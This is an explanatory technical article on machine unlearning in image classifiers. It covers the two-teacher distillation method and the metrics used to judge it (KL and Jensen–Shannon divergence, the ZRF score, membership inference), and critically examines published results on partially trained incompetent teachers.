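# Partially trained teachers in machine unlearning: how much training they need and whether they bring a model closer to retraining

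## Machine unlearning with a competent and an incompetent teacher

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some of its data. Demand for it comes largely from privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the right to erasure or "right to be forgotten", lets people require an organisation, on certain grounds, to delete their personal data without undue delay. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, called this one of the most frequently exercised GDPR rights.

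A record is easy to delete from a database, but its influence remains in a model trained on it, because training adjusted the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs). *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights* (Shrishak, 2025), a report for the EDPB's expert programme, therefore divides erasure into two tasks: deleting the data and deleting their influence on the model.

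People also use "unlearning" for removing dangerous knowledge, toxic language or an artist's style from a model. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, propose keeping the word for those wider aims and calling the removal of particular examples "untraining". *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) instead proposes reserving "machine unlearning" for removing a precisely specified set of training data. This second usage is older and fits the method described here.

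### The retrained model as the standard

A deletion request divides the training data into a forget set, which holds the examples whose influence must be removed, and a retain set, which holds everything else. The original model is trained on both sets. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone, using the same procedure.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons for retraining from scratch instead of subtracting what the forgotten examples contributed. Nobody has an efficient way to measure how one data point changed the weights of a deep network. Training is also incremental, so every update after an example is first used depends implicitly on that example. Retraining avoids the difficulty because it never uses the forgotten data. The paper therefore defines a procedure as unlearning a point if training on the point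 and then unlearning it gives the same distribution of models as never training on it. The definition refers to a distribution because training is random, and two runs on identical data end in different models if the starting weights and the order of examples differ.

A later definition, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work by Neel and others, asks only for closeness. For every set R of possible models, it requires

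Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ,

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. Setting ε and δ to zero brings back the strict version. Experiments on image classifiers usually check something weaker than either, namely whether an unlearned model's outputs resemble those of a retrained one.

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) noted in *Making AI Forget You* that for many models, full retraining is the only way to remove data completely and is often computationally impractical. Shrishak considers it workable for small models but very expensive for large ones, especially when there are many deletion requests. The law has not settled whether a developer must retrain despite the cost. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, report that one group of scholars argues a person can demand full retraining under Article 17, while guidance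 from the French regulator CNIL accepts very high cost as a reason to refuse. If a developer processed the data unlawfully, regulators may order the erasure of a whole dataset or of the model, according to the EDPB (2024), and may take retraining into account as a remedy.

One way to reduce the computation needed for retraining is to plan for deletion in advance. Bourtoule and colleagues split the training data into separate shards, train a model on each, and retrain only the model whose shard contained the deleted record. On the simple Purchase task, this was 4.63 times faster than full retraining. On the large ImageNet image dataset, it was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19 percentage points, though transfer learning reduced that loss to about two points. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the original trained model. It needs no preparation, but it doesn't guarantee that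 the deleted data's influence is gone.

### What retraining does to forgotten examples

Whether a model should misclassify an image it has forgotten depends on what remains in the retain set. In the 2023 conference paper *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues introduced the two-teacher method and tested it on three kinds of forget set: a whole class, a sub-class inside a broader class, and a random selection of examples. For the sub-classes, they used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, and trained models to predict only the 20 broader groups that contain those categories. They then removed a single category, such as babies from the group "people". The random examples came from a dataset for detecting epileptic seizures.

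| Forget set | Kind | Original model's accuracy on it | Retrained model's accuracy on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class of CIFAR-10 (ten classes of photographs) | whole class | 81% | 0% |
| Rockets, within "vehicles" | sub-class | 82% | 3% |
| Babies, within "people" | sub-class | 93% | 82% |
| 50 seizure records | random examples | 98% | 70% |

When a whole class is removed, the retrained model has no examples from which to learn the label, so it never classifies that class correctly. A model retrained without rockets does almost as badly on them, presumably because they look so little like the other vehicles. A model retrained without babies still classifies most of them correctly, because it has learned from the boys, girls, men and women in the retain set. In a further test, on a model that recognises activities from smartphone sensors, retraining without one person's data left accuracy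 on that person at 99%. Triantafillou and colleagues describe the aim as removing only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set, so the model may keep what it could have learned from other data.

### Distillation and KL divergence

For each image, a classifier outputs a probability for each class, and these probabilities add up to one. It might give 0.90 to vehicles and 0.04 to people, and split the remaining 0.06 among the other classes. In knowledge distillation, one network, the student, learns to reproduce the probabilities of another network, the teacher, whereas ordinary training would give it only the correct label.

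A teacher's full probabilities carry much more information than a label. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a speech-recognition model on 3% of the usual data. It reached 44.5% test accuracy with ordinary labels and 57.0% with the probabilities of a teacher trained on all the data, close to the 58.9% that training on the full dataset gave. Unlearning can also train a student on a teacher's probabilities, but with a teacher that has learned nothing about the examples to be forgotten.

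Training of this kind needs a number for how far the student is from the teacher. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p || q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where p is the teacher's distribution, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the classes. The distribution p is the target. The divergence is zero only when the two agree on every class, and it grows without limit if the student's probability approaches zero for a class to which the teacher gives weight. Swapping p and q changes the value. (The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which researchers use to compare finished models, is a symmetric relative.)

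### The two-teacher method

Chundawat and colleagues use three networks. The competent teacher is the original model with its weights frozen. The incompetent teacher has not been trained on the forget set. In the basic version it is a random teacher, which has random weights and no training at all. The student is initialized as a copy of the original model, so it starts with everything that model learned, including what it learned from the forget set.

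The student then trains on the whole forget set and a part of the retain set, 30% of it in the image experiments. Each example carries a marker u, which is 1 if the example belongs to the forget set and 0 if it belongs to the retain set. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

L = (1 − u) · KL(competent || student) + u · KL(incompetent || student).

For each example, one of the two terms is zero, so the student moves towards the original model on retained images and towards the incompetent teacher on forgotten ones. The formula does not use the correct labels. In the image experiments, one pass through these data was enough. The teachers are then no longer needed, and the student is the unlearned model.

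A small invented example shows how an update works. A classifier with four classes (vehicles, people, trees and fish) has to forget rockets, which it has learned to label as vehicles. The student gives a rocket photograph the probabilities 0.90, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03. A random teacher's outputs are roughly even, so the example uses a target of 0.25 for each class. The KL divergence from teacher to student is then about 1.20, using natural logarithms (0.95 in the other direction). The network computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which is 0.90 − 0.25 = +0.65 for vehicles and about −0.2 for each of the other classes. Training moves against the slope, so the score for vehicles falls and the other three rise.

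For a tractor image from the retain set, the student and competent teacher are still identical, and both output 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The divergence and its slope are both zero, so the retained image has no effect on the first update. But the network uses many of the same weights for tractors and rockets, so the update on the rocket might also change the student's output for the tractor to 0.75, 0.09, 0.08 and 0.08. The divergence is now about 0.03, the slope for vehicles is −0.10, and the next update pushes the tractor's vehicle score back up. Without the competent teacher, nothing would correct that drop, and the random targets would gradually damage the model's performance on retained data.

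*MALTO at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) adapts the dual-teacher method to language models. *RULER* (2026) uses a reduced version as a comparison method, replacing the competent teacher with the true labels on the retain set.

### Why the student should not be as wrong as possible

A cruder method would train the model to get every forgotten example wrong. Chundawat and colleagues illustrate the problem with a class of aeroplanes that includes Boeings and other makes. Suppose the model must forget the Boeing images. A model retrained without them would still classify most Boeings as aeroplanes, because it would have learned from the other aircraft. A model that reliably classifies Boeings as animals or mushrooms must still recognise them to be so consistently wrong, so it has kept the information. It also makes no such errors on other unfamiliar aircraft, and this pattern reveals that someone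 tampered with it. The paper calls this the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

Unusual error on forgotten examples is also a privacy problem. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) studies an attacker who has a data record, can query a model, and wants to know whether the record was in the training set. The attack trains a second model to recognise how the first model's outputs differ between examples it was trained on and examples it was not. Unusual confidence can reveal that an example was in the training set, and unusual error on a forgotten example could reveal the same thing.

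On the seizure data, the retrained model classified 70% of the 50 forgotten records correctly, and the two-teacher student classified 74% correctly. Amnesiac learning, an earlier method that fine-tunes the model on random labels for the forget set, overshot. Its model classified only 30% correctly, far less than leaving those records out of training would explain.

The two-teacher method has the same fault, though. A membership inference attack on the rocket images gave a membership probability of 0.98 for the original model, 0.52 for the retrained model and 0.00 for the student. The researchers count a lower figure as better, but if the retrained model is the standard, the student is about as far below it as the original model was above it.

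### What the choice of incompetent teacher leaves open

The rocket result suggests a problem with the targets. If the student copied a random teacher exactly, it would spread its probability almost evenly over the classes for every forgotten image, whereas the retrained model would be fairly sure of many of them. With 20 classes, exact copying would reduce accuracy to around 5%. In the experiment, the student still classified 77% of the baby photographs correctly, against 82% for the retrained model, so the copying was incomplete and "people" remained the top class for most babies. However, accuracy depends only on which class ranks first, so a correct prediction with a narrow lead counts as much as one that is nearly certain.

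According to *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026), the target for a forgotten example should be the retrained model's prediction. Getting that prediction requires retraining, so the incompetent teacher serves as a stand-in, but the two-teacher loss does not require this stand-in to be random. *Neural Machine Unranking* (Hou, Finke and Cosma, 2024) formulates the framework with a general teacher for the forget set, of which the untrained network is one instance.

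An obvious candidate is a partially trained teacher, a network trained briefly on part of the retain set. Its training data includes other aeroplanes but no Boeings, so its output for a Boeing might partly resemble a retrained model's. Chundawat and colleagues tried such a teacher but did not settle how much training it should have. It remains unclear how much it needs before its targets resemble the retrained model's predictions, and whether a student that copies those targets ends up any closer to a retrained model than one that copies a teacher with random weights.

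## Measuring the distance between output distributions

Accuracy ignores how confident a prediction is, so a proper comparison of a student with a retrained model must measure the distance between their whole output distributions. Cho, Hwang and colleagues, in *Reference-specific unlearning metrics can hide the truth*, argue for this kind of comparison in language models. For classifiers, Chundawat and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, and Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025), in *LoTUS*, recommend it as more sensitive than accuracy.

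### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Take two distributions p and q over the same classes, and let m = (p + q)/2 be their average, class by class. The JS divergence is

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p || m) + ½ KL(q || m).

Unlike KL divergence, the measure is symmetric, so swapping p and q does not change its value. It is zero only when p and q assign the same probability to every class.

JS divergence also has an upper limit of log 2, which is 0.693 with natural logarithms (nats) and 1 with base-2 logarithms (bits). The average mᵢ is at least half of pᵢ, so the ratio pᵢ/mᵢ is at most 2 and KL(p || m) is at most log 2. The same holds for q. Two distributions reach the limit when they have no class in common, for example when one model is certain of "vehicles" and the other of "fish". KL divergence is infinite in that case. Some researchers also train models on JS divergence. *f-FUM* (2026) uses it for stability,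 citing the bound, and *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) builds an unlearning method for language models on it.

*Jensen–Shannon Divergence (JSD)*, from infomeasure, gives an equivalent formula, H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), where H is entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. The JS divergence is thus the extra spread from mixing the two distributions.

Suppose a model is fully confident in one of 20 classes, and compare it with a uniform prediction, which gives each class 0.05. Their average gives 0.525 to the chosen class and 0.025 to each of the other 19. Then

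KL(confident || m) = ln(1/0.525) ≈ 0.644

KL(uniform || m) = 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.525) + 19 · 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.025) ≈ 0.541

and half of their sum is about 0.59 nats, or 0.85 bits. Total confidence and total ignorance are thus about 85% of the maximum distance apart. The invented rocket and tractor predictions from the worked example of the two-teacher method give a sense of the lower part of the scale.

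| Pair of predictions | JS divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Certain of one class / certain of another | 0.693 |
| Certain of one class / uniform over 20 classes | 0.59 |
| Rocket: 0.90 for vehicles / uniform over 4 classes | 0.24 |
| Tractor: 0.85 for vehicles / 0.75 for vehicles | 0.008 |

To compare two models, researchers calculate the divergence for each forgotten example and take the average. This average can hide large differences on individual examples. An average of 0.04 nats could mean that the models differ by 0.04 nats on every example, or that they agree perfectly on 94% of the examples and disagree as much as possible on the other 6%. The second case would be a poor result for the people whose records are in that 6%.

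### The zero retrain forgetting score

Measuring the distance to a retrained model requires training one, which is the expense that unlearning is supposed to avoid. Chundawat and colleagues therefore proposed the zero retrain forgetting (ZRF) score, which uses a random teacher as the point of comparison:

ZRF = 1 − (1/n) Σ JS(student(x), random teacher(x)),

where the sum runs over the n examples in the forget set. The score is 1 if the student's outputs equal the random network's, and it falls as the student's predictions become more definite. The paper gives its range as 0 to 1, which fits base-2 logarithms. In nats it could not fall below 0.31.

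According to Chundawat and colleagues, the ideal score is whatever the retrained model would get, and it depends on the model, the dataset and the forget set. For Boeings it is below 1, because the predictions of a model retrained without them are still far from random. A student that scores higher than the retrained model is more uncertain about the forgotten images than a model that never saw them.

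A random network's outputs are roughly uniform, so the score reflects how widely the student spreads its probability and hardly depends on which classes receive it. A student that puts all its probability on "mushroom" for every image of a Boeing would get about the same low score as one that puts it all on "aeroplane". Even if the student's score exactly matches the retrained model's, the two may still make different predictions.

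The ideal ZRF score is unknown without a retrained model. Chundawat and colleagues suggest estimating it with the score on a test set, because the model has not learned anything specific about those images. This is reasonable when the forget set is a random sample, but it works less well when the forget set is all the rockets. Most test images are not rockets, and the original model recognises the test rockets because it trained on other rockets, which a retrained model would not have done.

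### What the random teacher achieved on five sub-classes

Chundawat and colleagues calculated all of these measures for students of a random teacher. The results below are for ResNet18, an 18-layer image network. Each row is a separate experiment that removed one sub-class, and each triple lists the values for the original model, the retrained model and the student, in that order.

| Forgotten sub-class | ZRF score | Membership-attack probability | JS, student to retrained |
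|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets | 0.87 / 0.93 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.52 / 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Mushrooms | 0.88 / 0.93 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.41 / 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Babies | 0.84 / 0.87 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Lamps | 0.88 / 0.94 / 0.98 | 0.98 / 0.43 / 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Sea | 0.84 / 0.87 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.88 / 0.42 | 0.07 |

The paper concludes from the JS divergence of 0.04 for rockets that the student's output distribution is very close to the retrained model's. The other two measures do not support this, because the student overshot the retrained model on both.

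For rockets, the original model's ZRF score was 0.06 below the retrained model's, and the student's was 0.06 above it. For babies and sea, the original model was 0.03 below the retrained one and the student was 0.11 above it, so by this measure unlearning moved the model further from the retrained one. The student came closer than the original model for only one of the five sub-classes, lamps. Chundawat and colleagues present the rise to 0.99 as a sign of effective forgetting, which is hard to reconcile with their own account of the ideal value.

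### Checking the scale of the reported divergence

The paper also reports an "activation distance" between the student and the retrained model, which compares output probabilities despite its name. It is the L2 distance between the two models' output distributions (the square root of the summed squared differences), averaged over the forget set. The distance can be at most √2, or about 1.41, and for rockets it is 0.67. The paper lists the same accuracies beside this figure and the JS divergence of 0.04, so both figures appear to describe the same pair of models.

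If two distributions are far apart in L2 distance, their JS divergence cannot be very small. The link is Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. In nats, it states that

KL(p || m) ≥ ½ ‖p − m‖₁²,

where ‖p − m‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between p and m. The argument then takes three steps.

1. Because m lies halfway between p and q, ‖p − m‖₁ is half of ‖p − q‖₁. This gives KL(p || m) ≥ ⅛ ‖p − q‖₁², and the same for q. So JS(p, q) ≥ ⅛ ‖p − q‖₁².
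2. Both distributions add up to one. If some classes gain a total probability a in going from p to q, the others lose the same total, and ‖p − q‖₁ = 2a. The squared gains add up to at most a², and so do the squared losses, which means that the squared L2 distance is at most 2a². Hence ‖p − q‖₁² = 4a² is at least twice the squared L2 distance, and JS(p, q) ≥ ¼ ‖p − q‖₂².
3. The average of a set of squares is never less than the square of the average. Over the whole forget set, therefore, mean JS ≥ ¼ (mean L2 distance)².

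With a mean L2 distance of 0.67, the mean JS divergence must be at least ¼ × 0.449, or about 0.11 nats (0.16 bits), but the reported value is 0.04. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because a divergence of 0.04 nats allows a mean L2 distance of at most 0.40. The figures for babies also conflict, since an activation (L2) distance of 0.65 requires a divergence of at least 0.10 nats and the paper gives 0.05. The paper cannot have computed both measures as it defines them.

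The ZRF scores also suggest that the JS values are too small. Before unlearning, a vision transformer in the same study classified 98% of rockets correctly and had a ZRF score of 0.91, which means its average divergence from the random teacher was 0.09. If that teacher's outputs were close to uniform, the transformer's average probability for its top class would have to be below 0.4, which would be oddly low for a model with such accuracy.

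The paper gives formulas but does not explain how its software added up the terms, which can change the scale. By default, PyTorch's *KLDivLoss*, a common function for calculating KL divergence, divides the sum by the number of classes as well as the number of examples. It also takes its two distributions in the opposite order from the usual notation. Division by 20 classes cannot be the whole explanation here, because it would limit JS divergence to 0.035 nats, or 0.05 bits, and the table contains a value of 0.07.

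It is therefore unsafe to read 0.04 as 6% of the maximum distance. Comparisons within the paper are more trustworthy if the same calculation produced every figure, because an error that multiplies all values by a constant doesn't change their order, although computing the KL divergence in the wrong direction might. This matters for partially trained teachers because the evidence for them includes JS differences of a few hundredths.

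### How far the original model was from the retrained one

A divergence needs a baseline for comparison. One useful baseline is the JS divergence between the original model and the retrained model, which is the distance before any unlearning. Another is the divergence between two models retrained with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as its starting weights). No unlearning method can reasonably be expected to get closer to a retrained model than a second retraining does.

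A student's distance from the retrained model is hard to interpret without knowing how far the original model was from the retrained one and how far apart two retrained models are. Chundawat and colleagues report neither distance. Suppose the student is 0.04 from the retrained model and two retrained models are 0.03 apart. If the original model was 0.30 away, unlearning has done almost everything it could, but if the original was also 0.04 away, unlearning has achieved nothing by this measure.

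Chundawat and colleagues' experiments on activity recognition, in which the model had to forget one of 30 people, show why the distance from the original model matters. In the paper's appendix, they varied how strongly the student trained on its teachers' outputs by changing the number of passes over the data, the share of the retain set used and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The table gives six of the 15 settings.

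| Passes | Share of retain set | Learning rate | Accuracy on the forgotten person | ZRF score | JS to retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.0001 | 100% | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.001 | 100% | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.001 | 98% | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.001 | 94% | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 30% | 0.001 | 91% | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.1 | 82% | 0.96 | 0.07 |

The original model had 100% accuracy on the forgotten person and a ZRF score of about 0.57. The retrained model had 99% accuracy and a ZRF score of about 0.72.

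The lowest divergence, 0.01, came from the two runs that left accuracy on the forgotten person at 100%. Their ZRF scores are also close to the original model's, so these runs barely changed its behaviour on the forget set. Stronger unlearning mostly moved the student further from the retrained model. These results suggest that the original model was itself about 0.01 from the retrained model, in which case leaving it unchanged would have matched or beaten every setting. The paper does not report that distance, and values rounded to two decimals are too coarse to confirm this.

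Chundawat and colleagues prefer the run with two passes, 30% of the retain set and a learning rate of 0.001, because its ZRF score matches the retrained model's. Its divergence of 0.03, which they describe as evidence that the two output distributions are very similar, is three times that of the runs that hardly unlearned anything. The student was as uncertain overall as the retrained model, but apparently on different examples or between different classes.

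This was an easy case for the original model. The retrained model had learned from the other 29 people's data nearly everything it needed to recognise the forgotten person's activities, so there was little to remove. For rockets, retraining removed nearly all accuracy, so the original and retrained models were probably far apart, and the student's accuracy of 2% suggests that it moved towards the retrained model. Babies are harder to judge because retraining changed accuracy much less.

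Some evaluations use the original model as the reference. In *Machine Unlearning Through Fine-Grained Model Parameters Perturbation*, Zuo, Tang and colleagues (2024) change some of a model's weights and then train it further on the retained data, stopping when its outputs on the forgotten data are similar to the original model's. Their forget sets are random samples, on which a retrained model may behave much like the original, but a model that had forgotten nothing would also pass this test.

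### How far apart two retrained models are

Retraining is random, so there is no single retrained model to match. If two retrained models typically differ by 0.03, a student 0.04 from one of them is close to ideal. A student 0.02 away is not meaningfully better than one 0.03 away.

The best evidence on random variation concerns accuracy. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained ResNet18 models on CIFAR images with 75 different seeds. They then ran each unlearning method ten times on every one of these original models. Among the methods was the two-teacher method with a random teacher, which other researchers usually call Bad Teacher. If a study averages its results over I original models and unlearns each of them J times, the variance of the average is

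(1/I) · (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J),

where σ²_train is the variance that comes from training the original model and σ²_unlearn is the variance that comes from the unlearning step. Raising J reduces only the second term. However many times a researcher repeats the unlearning, the luck of having started from one particular original model remains.

When the two-teacher method removed a whole class, forget-set accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points from training and 1.3 from unlearning. To estimate that accuracy with a 95% confidence interval one percentage point wide, a researcher would need about 45 original models on average, with four unlearning runs on each. Chundawat and colleagues ran their algorithm five times, saw no significant variation, and reported single runs for the other results. Lanyon and colleagues say that such repetitions normally start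 from one original model, so they miss the variation from training.

Other methods vary far more. Over ten seeds in *SUPREME* (2026), the accuracy of a method that assigns random labels to a random forget set differed from the retrained model's by an average of 49 points, with a standard deviation of 34 points. That spread comes from the random choice of forget set as well as from randomness in training and unlearning.

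Lanyon and colleagues found that the retrained models' accuracy usually varied less than the unlearned models' did. This is only partly reassuring, because two models with the same accuracy can make mistakes on different images and assign different probabilities even where both are right. The differences may well be largest on the forget set. The retain set has no examples showing how to label a rocket, so one retrained model might favour "household furniture" and another "large man-made outdoor things", and both would have an accuracy near zero. Cui and Pei (2026) similarly note in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* that two students with the same data and teacher can end up substantially different if they start from different random weights.

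No one seems to have published the JS divergence between retrained versions of these classifiers. Measuring it would be simple but would take a lot of compute. A researcher could retrain several models with different seeds, calculate their average divergence from one another on the forget set, and report it beside the student's average divergence from all of them. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a gap of 0.02 between two students is larger than the difference a change of seed would make.

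### A JS measure that needs no retrained model

Spartalis and colleagues proposed a different way to avoid retraining, the retrain-free JS divergence. It rests on the idea that a model should treat a forgotten image as it treats images it has never seen. The calculation compares the unlearned model on the forget set with the original model on unseen images, such as a validation set. For each class c, it averages the unlearned model's probabilities over the forgotten images of that class to give P_c, and the original model's probabilities over the unseen images of that class to give Q_c. The measure is the average divergence over the K classes:

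retrain-free JS = (1/K) Σ JS(P_c, Q_c).

Its ideal value is always zero, whereas the ideal ZRF score changes from case to case. It also needs no random network.

In the LoTUS experiments, the linear correlation between this measure and the ordinary JS divergence averaged 0.92, with a spread of 0.04. That is high enough to tell a successful method from a poor one, but it leaves about 15% of the variation in one measure unexplained by the other. The measure might therefore not distinguish two students whose divergences are close, as they may be when only the amount of teacher training differs.

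Spartalis and colleagues used the measure on ImageNet, where they considered retraining impractical. In units of 10⁻⁴, their baseline, the original model without unlearning, scored 1.22, and the two-teacher method scored 3.16, with a standard deviation of 3.25 over three runs. Of the nine methods in the comparison, only LoTUS, which softens the original model's own predictions, did better than the baseline, with a score of 1.11.

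The ordinary JS divergences in the LoTUS paper are also in units of 10⁻⁴. For the two-teacher method on CIFAR-100 with ResNet18, the figure is 4.3 × 10⁻⁴, about a hundredth of the 0.04 that Chundawat and colleagues reported for rockets. The tasks differ, but these values also look too small for the stated formula. On Tiny-ImageNet, random labelling left forget-set accuracy 29 points below the retrained model's on average, with a reported divergence of 0.64 × 10⁻⁴. By the inequality derived above, the mean L2 distance could then be at most 0.016. A difference that small could change the top class on 29% of the images only if the retrained model's top two probabilities for those images differed by less than 0.08 on average. JS values from different papers are therefore not comparable unless the calculations are known to match.

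The retrain-free measure also discards information because it averages predictions before comparing them. If a student gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on half of the images and 0.1 on the other half, its average is 0.5, the same as for a model that gives 0.5 every time. The two would look identical despite very different predictions for individual people's images.

More importantly, the forgotten and unseen images must be alike. Spartalis and colleagues assume this for forget sets that contain only some of a class's images, and they treat the removal of whole classes separately. The assumption also fails when the forget set is a sub-class, such as rockets within "vehicles". The unseen images labelled "vehicles" are mostly not rockets, and the original model recognises nearly all of these images. A student would therefore score well for continuing to call rockets vehicles, even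 though the retrained model did so for only 3% of them.

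## The first experiments with partially trained teachers

Chundawat and colleagues tried a partially trained teacher on only two sub-classes, rockets and mushrooms. In a further test, on CIFAR-10, they used such a teacher to remove a whole class from two different networks. The paper has no other evidence on partially trained teachers, and it gives JS divergences only for rockets and mushrooms.

### Training and unlearning on CIFARSuper20

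The sub-class tests use the 20-group version of CIFAR-100, which the paper calls CIFARSuper20. Rockets share a group with lawn mowers, streetcars, tanks and tractors, and mushrooms share one with apples, oranges, pears and sweet peppers. Each category has 500 training images, so the forget set, which is one category, is 1% of the training data.

Chundawat and colleagues built the original model from a network pretrained on another collection of images, which they trained for five epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 256 images. The learning rate was 0.001 for the final layer and 0.0001 for the pretrained layers. Pretraining helps explain how the model reached about 86% accuracy on the retained categories in five epochs. It also weakens the retrained model as a standard of comparison. If that model started from the same pretrained network, it may have learned from other pictures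 of mushrooms, even though it never trained on CIFAR's.

For unlearning, each student made one pass through the 500 forgotten images and 30% of the retain set (about 14,850 images) at a learning rate of 0.0001. The forget set made up only about 3% of the images in that pass, which may be one reason the students did not fully copy the incompetent teacher.

### Cheaper teachers with no training

The incompetent teacher does not need the same architecture as the student, and even a very small network can produce uninformative outputs. Chundawat and colleagues tried three untrained teachers for a ResNet34 student: another ResNet34, a smaller ResNet18, and a generator that adds Gaussian noise to equal class probabilities.

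| Untrained teacher | Rockets: forget accuracy | Rockets: retain accuracy | Mushrooms: forget accuracy | Mushrooms: retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 1% | 85.8% | 5% | 85.6% |
| ResNet18 | 15% | 85.9% | 1% | 85.8% |
| Random generator | 5% | 86.0% | 11% | 83.4% |
| *Retrained model, for comparison* | 4% | 85.3% | 2% | 85.9% |

The paper calls the change in performance negligible, which is mostly true of the retain set. The largest exception there was the mushroom student trained with the generator, which scored two and a half points below the retrained model. Forget accuracy was much more uneven. With the ResNet18 teacher, it was 11 points above the retrained model's on rockets but within one point of it on mushrooms. With the generator, it was within one point on rockets and nine points off on mushrooms.

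None of these teachers had any information about rockets or mushrooms, yet their students' forget accuracies differed by up to 14 points for rockets and 10 for mushrooms. The teachers' flat targets may explain this. When every class has a probability of about 5%, a slight bias decides which one ranks first, and each random network has its own bias. Any single comparison between a random teacher and a partially trained one could therefore be off by a similar amount. The paper gives no JS divergences for these students, so it is unclear whether their full output distributions varied as much.

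### One epoch of teacher training

For the sub-class test, Chundawat and colleagues trained the incompetent teacher for one epoch on half of the retain set. With batches of 256, it would receive about 97 weight updates, a tenth of the roughly 970 that the retrained model would receive in five epochs on the whole retain set. The accuracies of the other models match the paper's ResNet18 results.

| Model | Rockets: forget / retain accuracy | Rockets: JS to retrained | Mushrooms: forget / retain accuracy | Mushrooms: JS to retrained |
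|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82% / 85.8% | not reported | 78% / 85.8% | not reported |
| Retrained | 3% / 85.8% | – | 4% / 85.4% | – |
| Student of random teacher | 2% / 85.1% | 0.04 | 1% / 84.8% | 0.04 |
| Student of partially trained teacher | 2% / 85.1% | 0.02 | 3% / 85.4% | 0.08 |

Replacing the random teacher halved the divergence for rockets but doubled it for mushrooms, and the average of the two rose from 0.04 to 0.05. Even allowing for rounding, the divergence fell by 0.01 to 0.03 for rockets and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 for mushrooms. The scale of the paper's JS values is in doubt, but the same calculation presumably produced all four, so an error in scale would not change the direction of either result.

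The accuracies don't reveal the mushroom result. Forget accuracy moved from 1% to 3%, closer to the retrained model's 4%, and retain accuracy rose to match the retrained model's. By accuracy alone, mushrooms would be the better of the two cases, because the rocket accuracies hardly changed. But the student and the retrained model both misclassify at least 96% of the mushrooms, and the new teacher may have led the student to favour different wrong classes from those the retrained model favours.

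The accuracy gains are small. The forget accuracies on CIFARSuper20 are all whole numbers, perhaps because they were measured on the 100 test images that CIFAR-100 has for each category. If so, the improvement on mushrooms is a difference of two images. Retain accuracy for mushrooms rose by 0.6 points, but the paper reports a spread of ±0.5 points across five runs with the random teacher.

The paper's text discusses only the rocket results. It reports the fall in divergence and a rise in retain accuracy from 85.05% to 85.07%, and concludes that a partially trained teacher improves accuracy and "may" also make the outputs more similar to the retrained model's. "May" is fair, since one of the two attempts succeeded, but the failure appears only in the table.

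### Removing a whole class

In the appendix, Chundawat and colleagues removed one class of CIFAR-10 and trained the teacher for two epochs on 50% of the retain set. They used ResNet18 and AllCNN, a network made up of convolutional layers.

| Model | ResNet18: forget / retain accuracy | AllCNN: forget / retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.01% / 77.86% | 91.02% / 82.64% |
| Retrained | 0% / 78.32% | 0% / 85.90% |
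| Student of random teacher | 4.22% / 78.46% | 9.16% / 81.74% |
| Student of partially trained teacher | 0% / 78.60% | 0.5% / 83.76% |

Forget accuracy fell to the retrained model's level or very close to it. A random teacher gives every class about 10% of the probability, including the forgotten one, so a student that copies it still predicts the forgotten class occasionally. A teacher trained only on the other nine classes never learns to predict it. On the retain set, AllCNN gained two points, which roughly halved its gap to the retrained model. ResNet18 gained 0.14 points and moved slightly further above the retrained model.

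The paper does not report JS divergence for this test, and any model that never predicts the forgotten label has zero accuracy on that class, regardless of how it divides probability among the other nine. UNSIR, an earlier class-removal method from the same group, also reached 0% on the forgotten class with both networks, but its retain accuracy was 7 points below the retrained model's on ResNet18 and 12 points below on AllCNN.

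The paper is inconsistent about which result is better. Its main text presents the 4.22% left by the random teacher as protecting privacy better, while the appendix counts 0% as an improvement because it is closer to retraining. The appendix is right if the retrained model is the standard.

### Limits of the design

The partially trained teacher did not move forget accuracy further from the retrained model's or lower retain accuracy in any of the four comparisons. The two JS results conflict, so they do not show whether brief training generally brings a student's output distribution closer to the retrained model's. Each JS value appears to come from a single run, and the paper reports no run-to-run spread for JS with any teacher, so either change could be due to chance.

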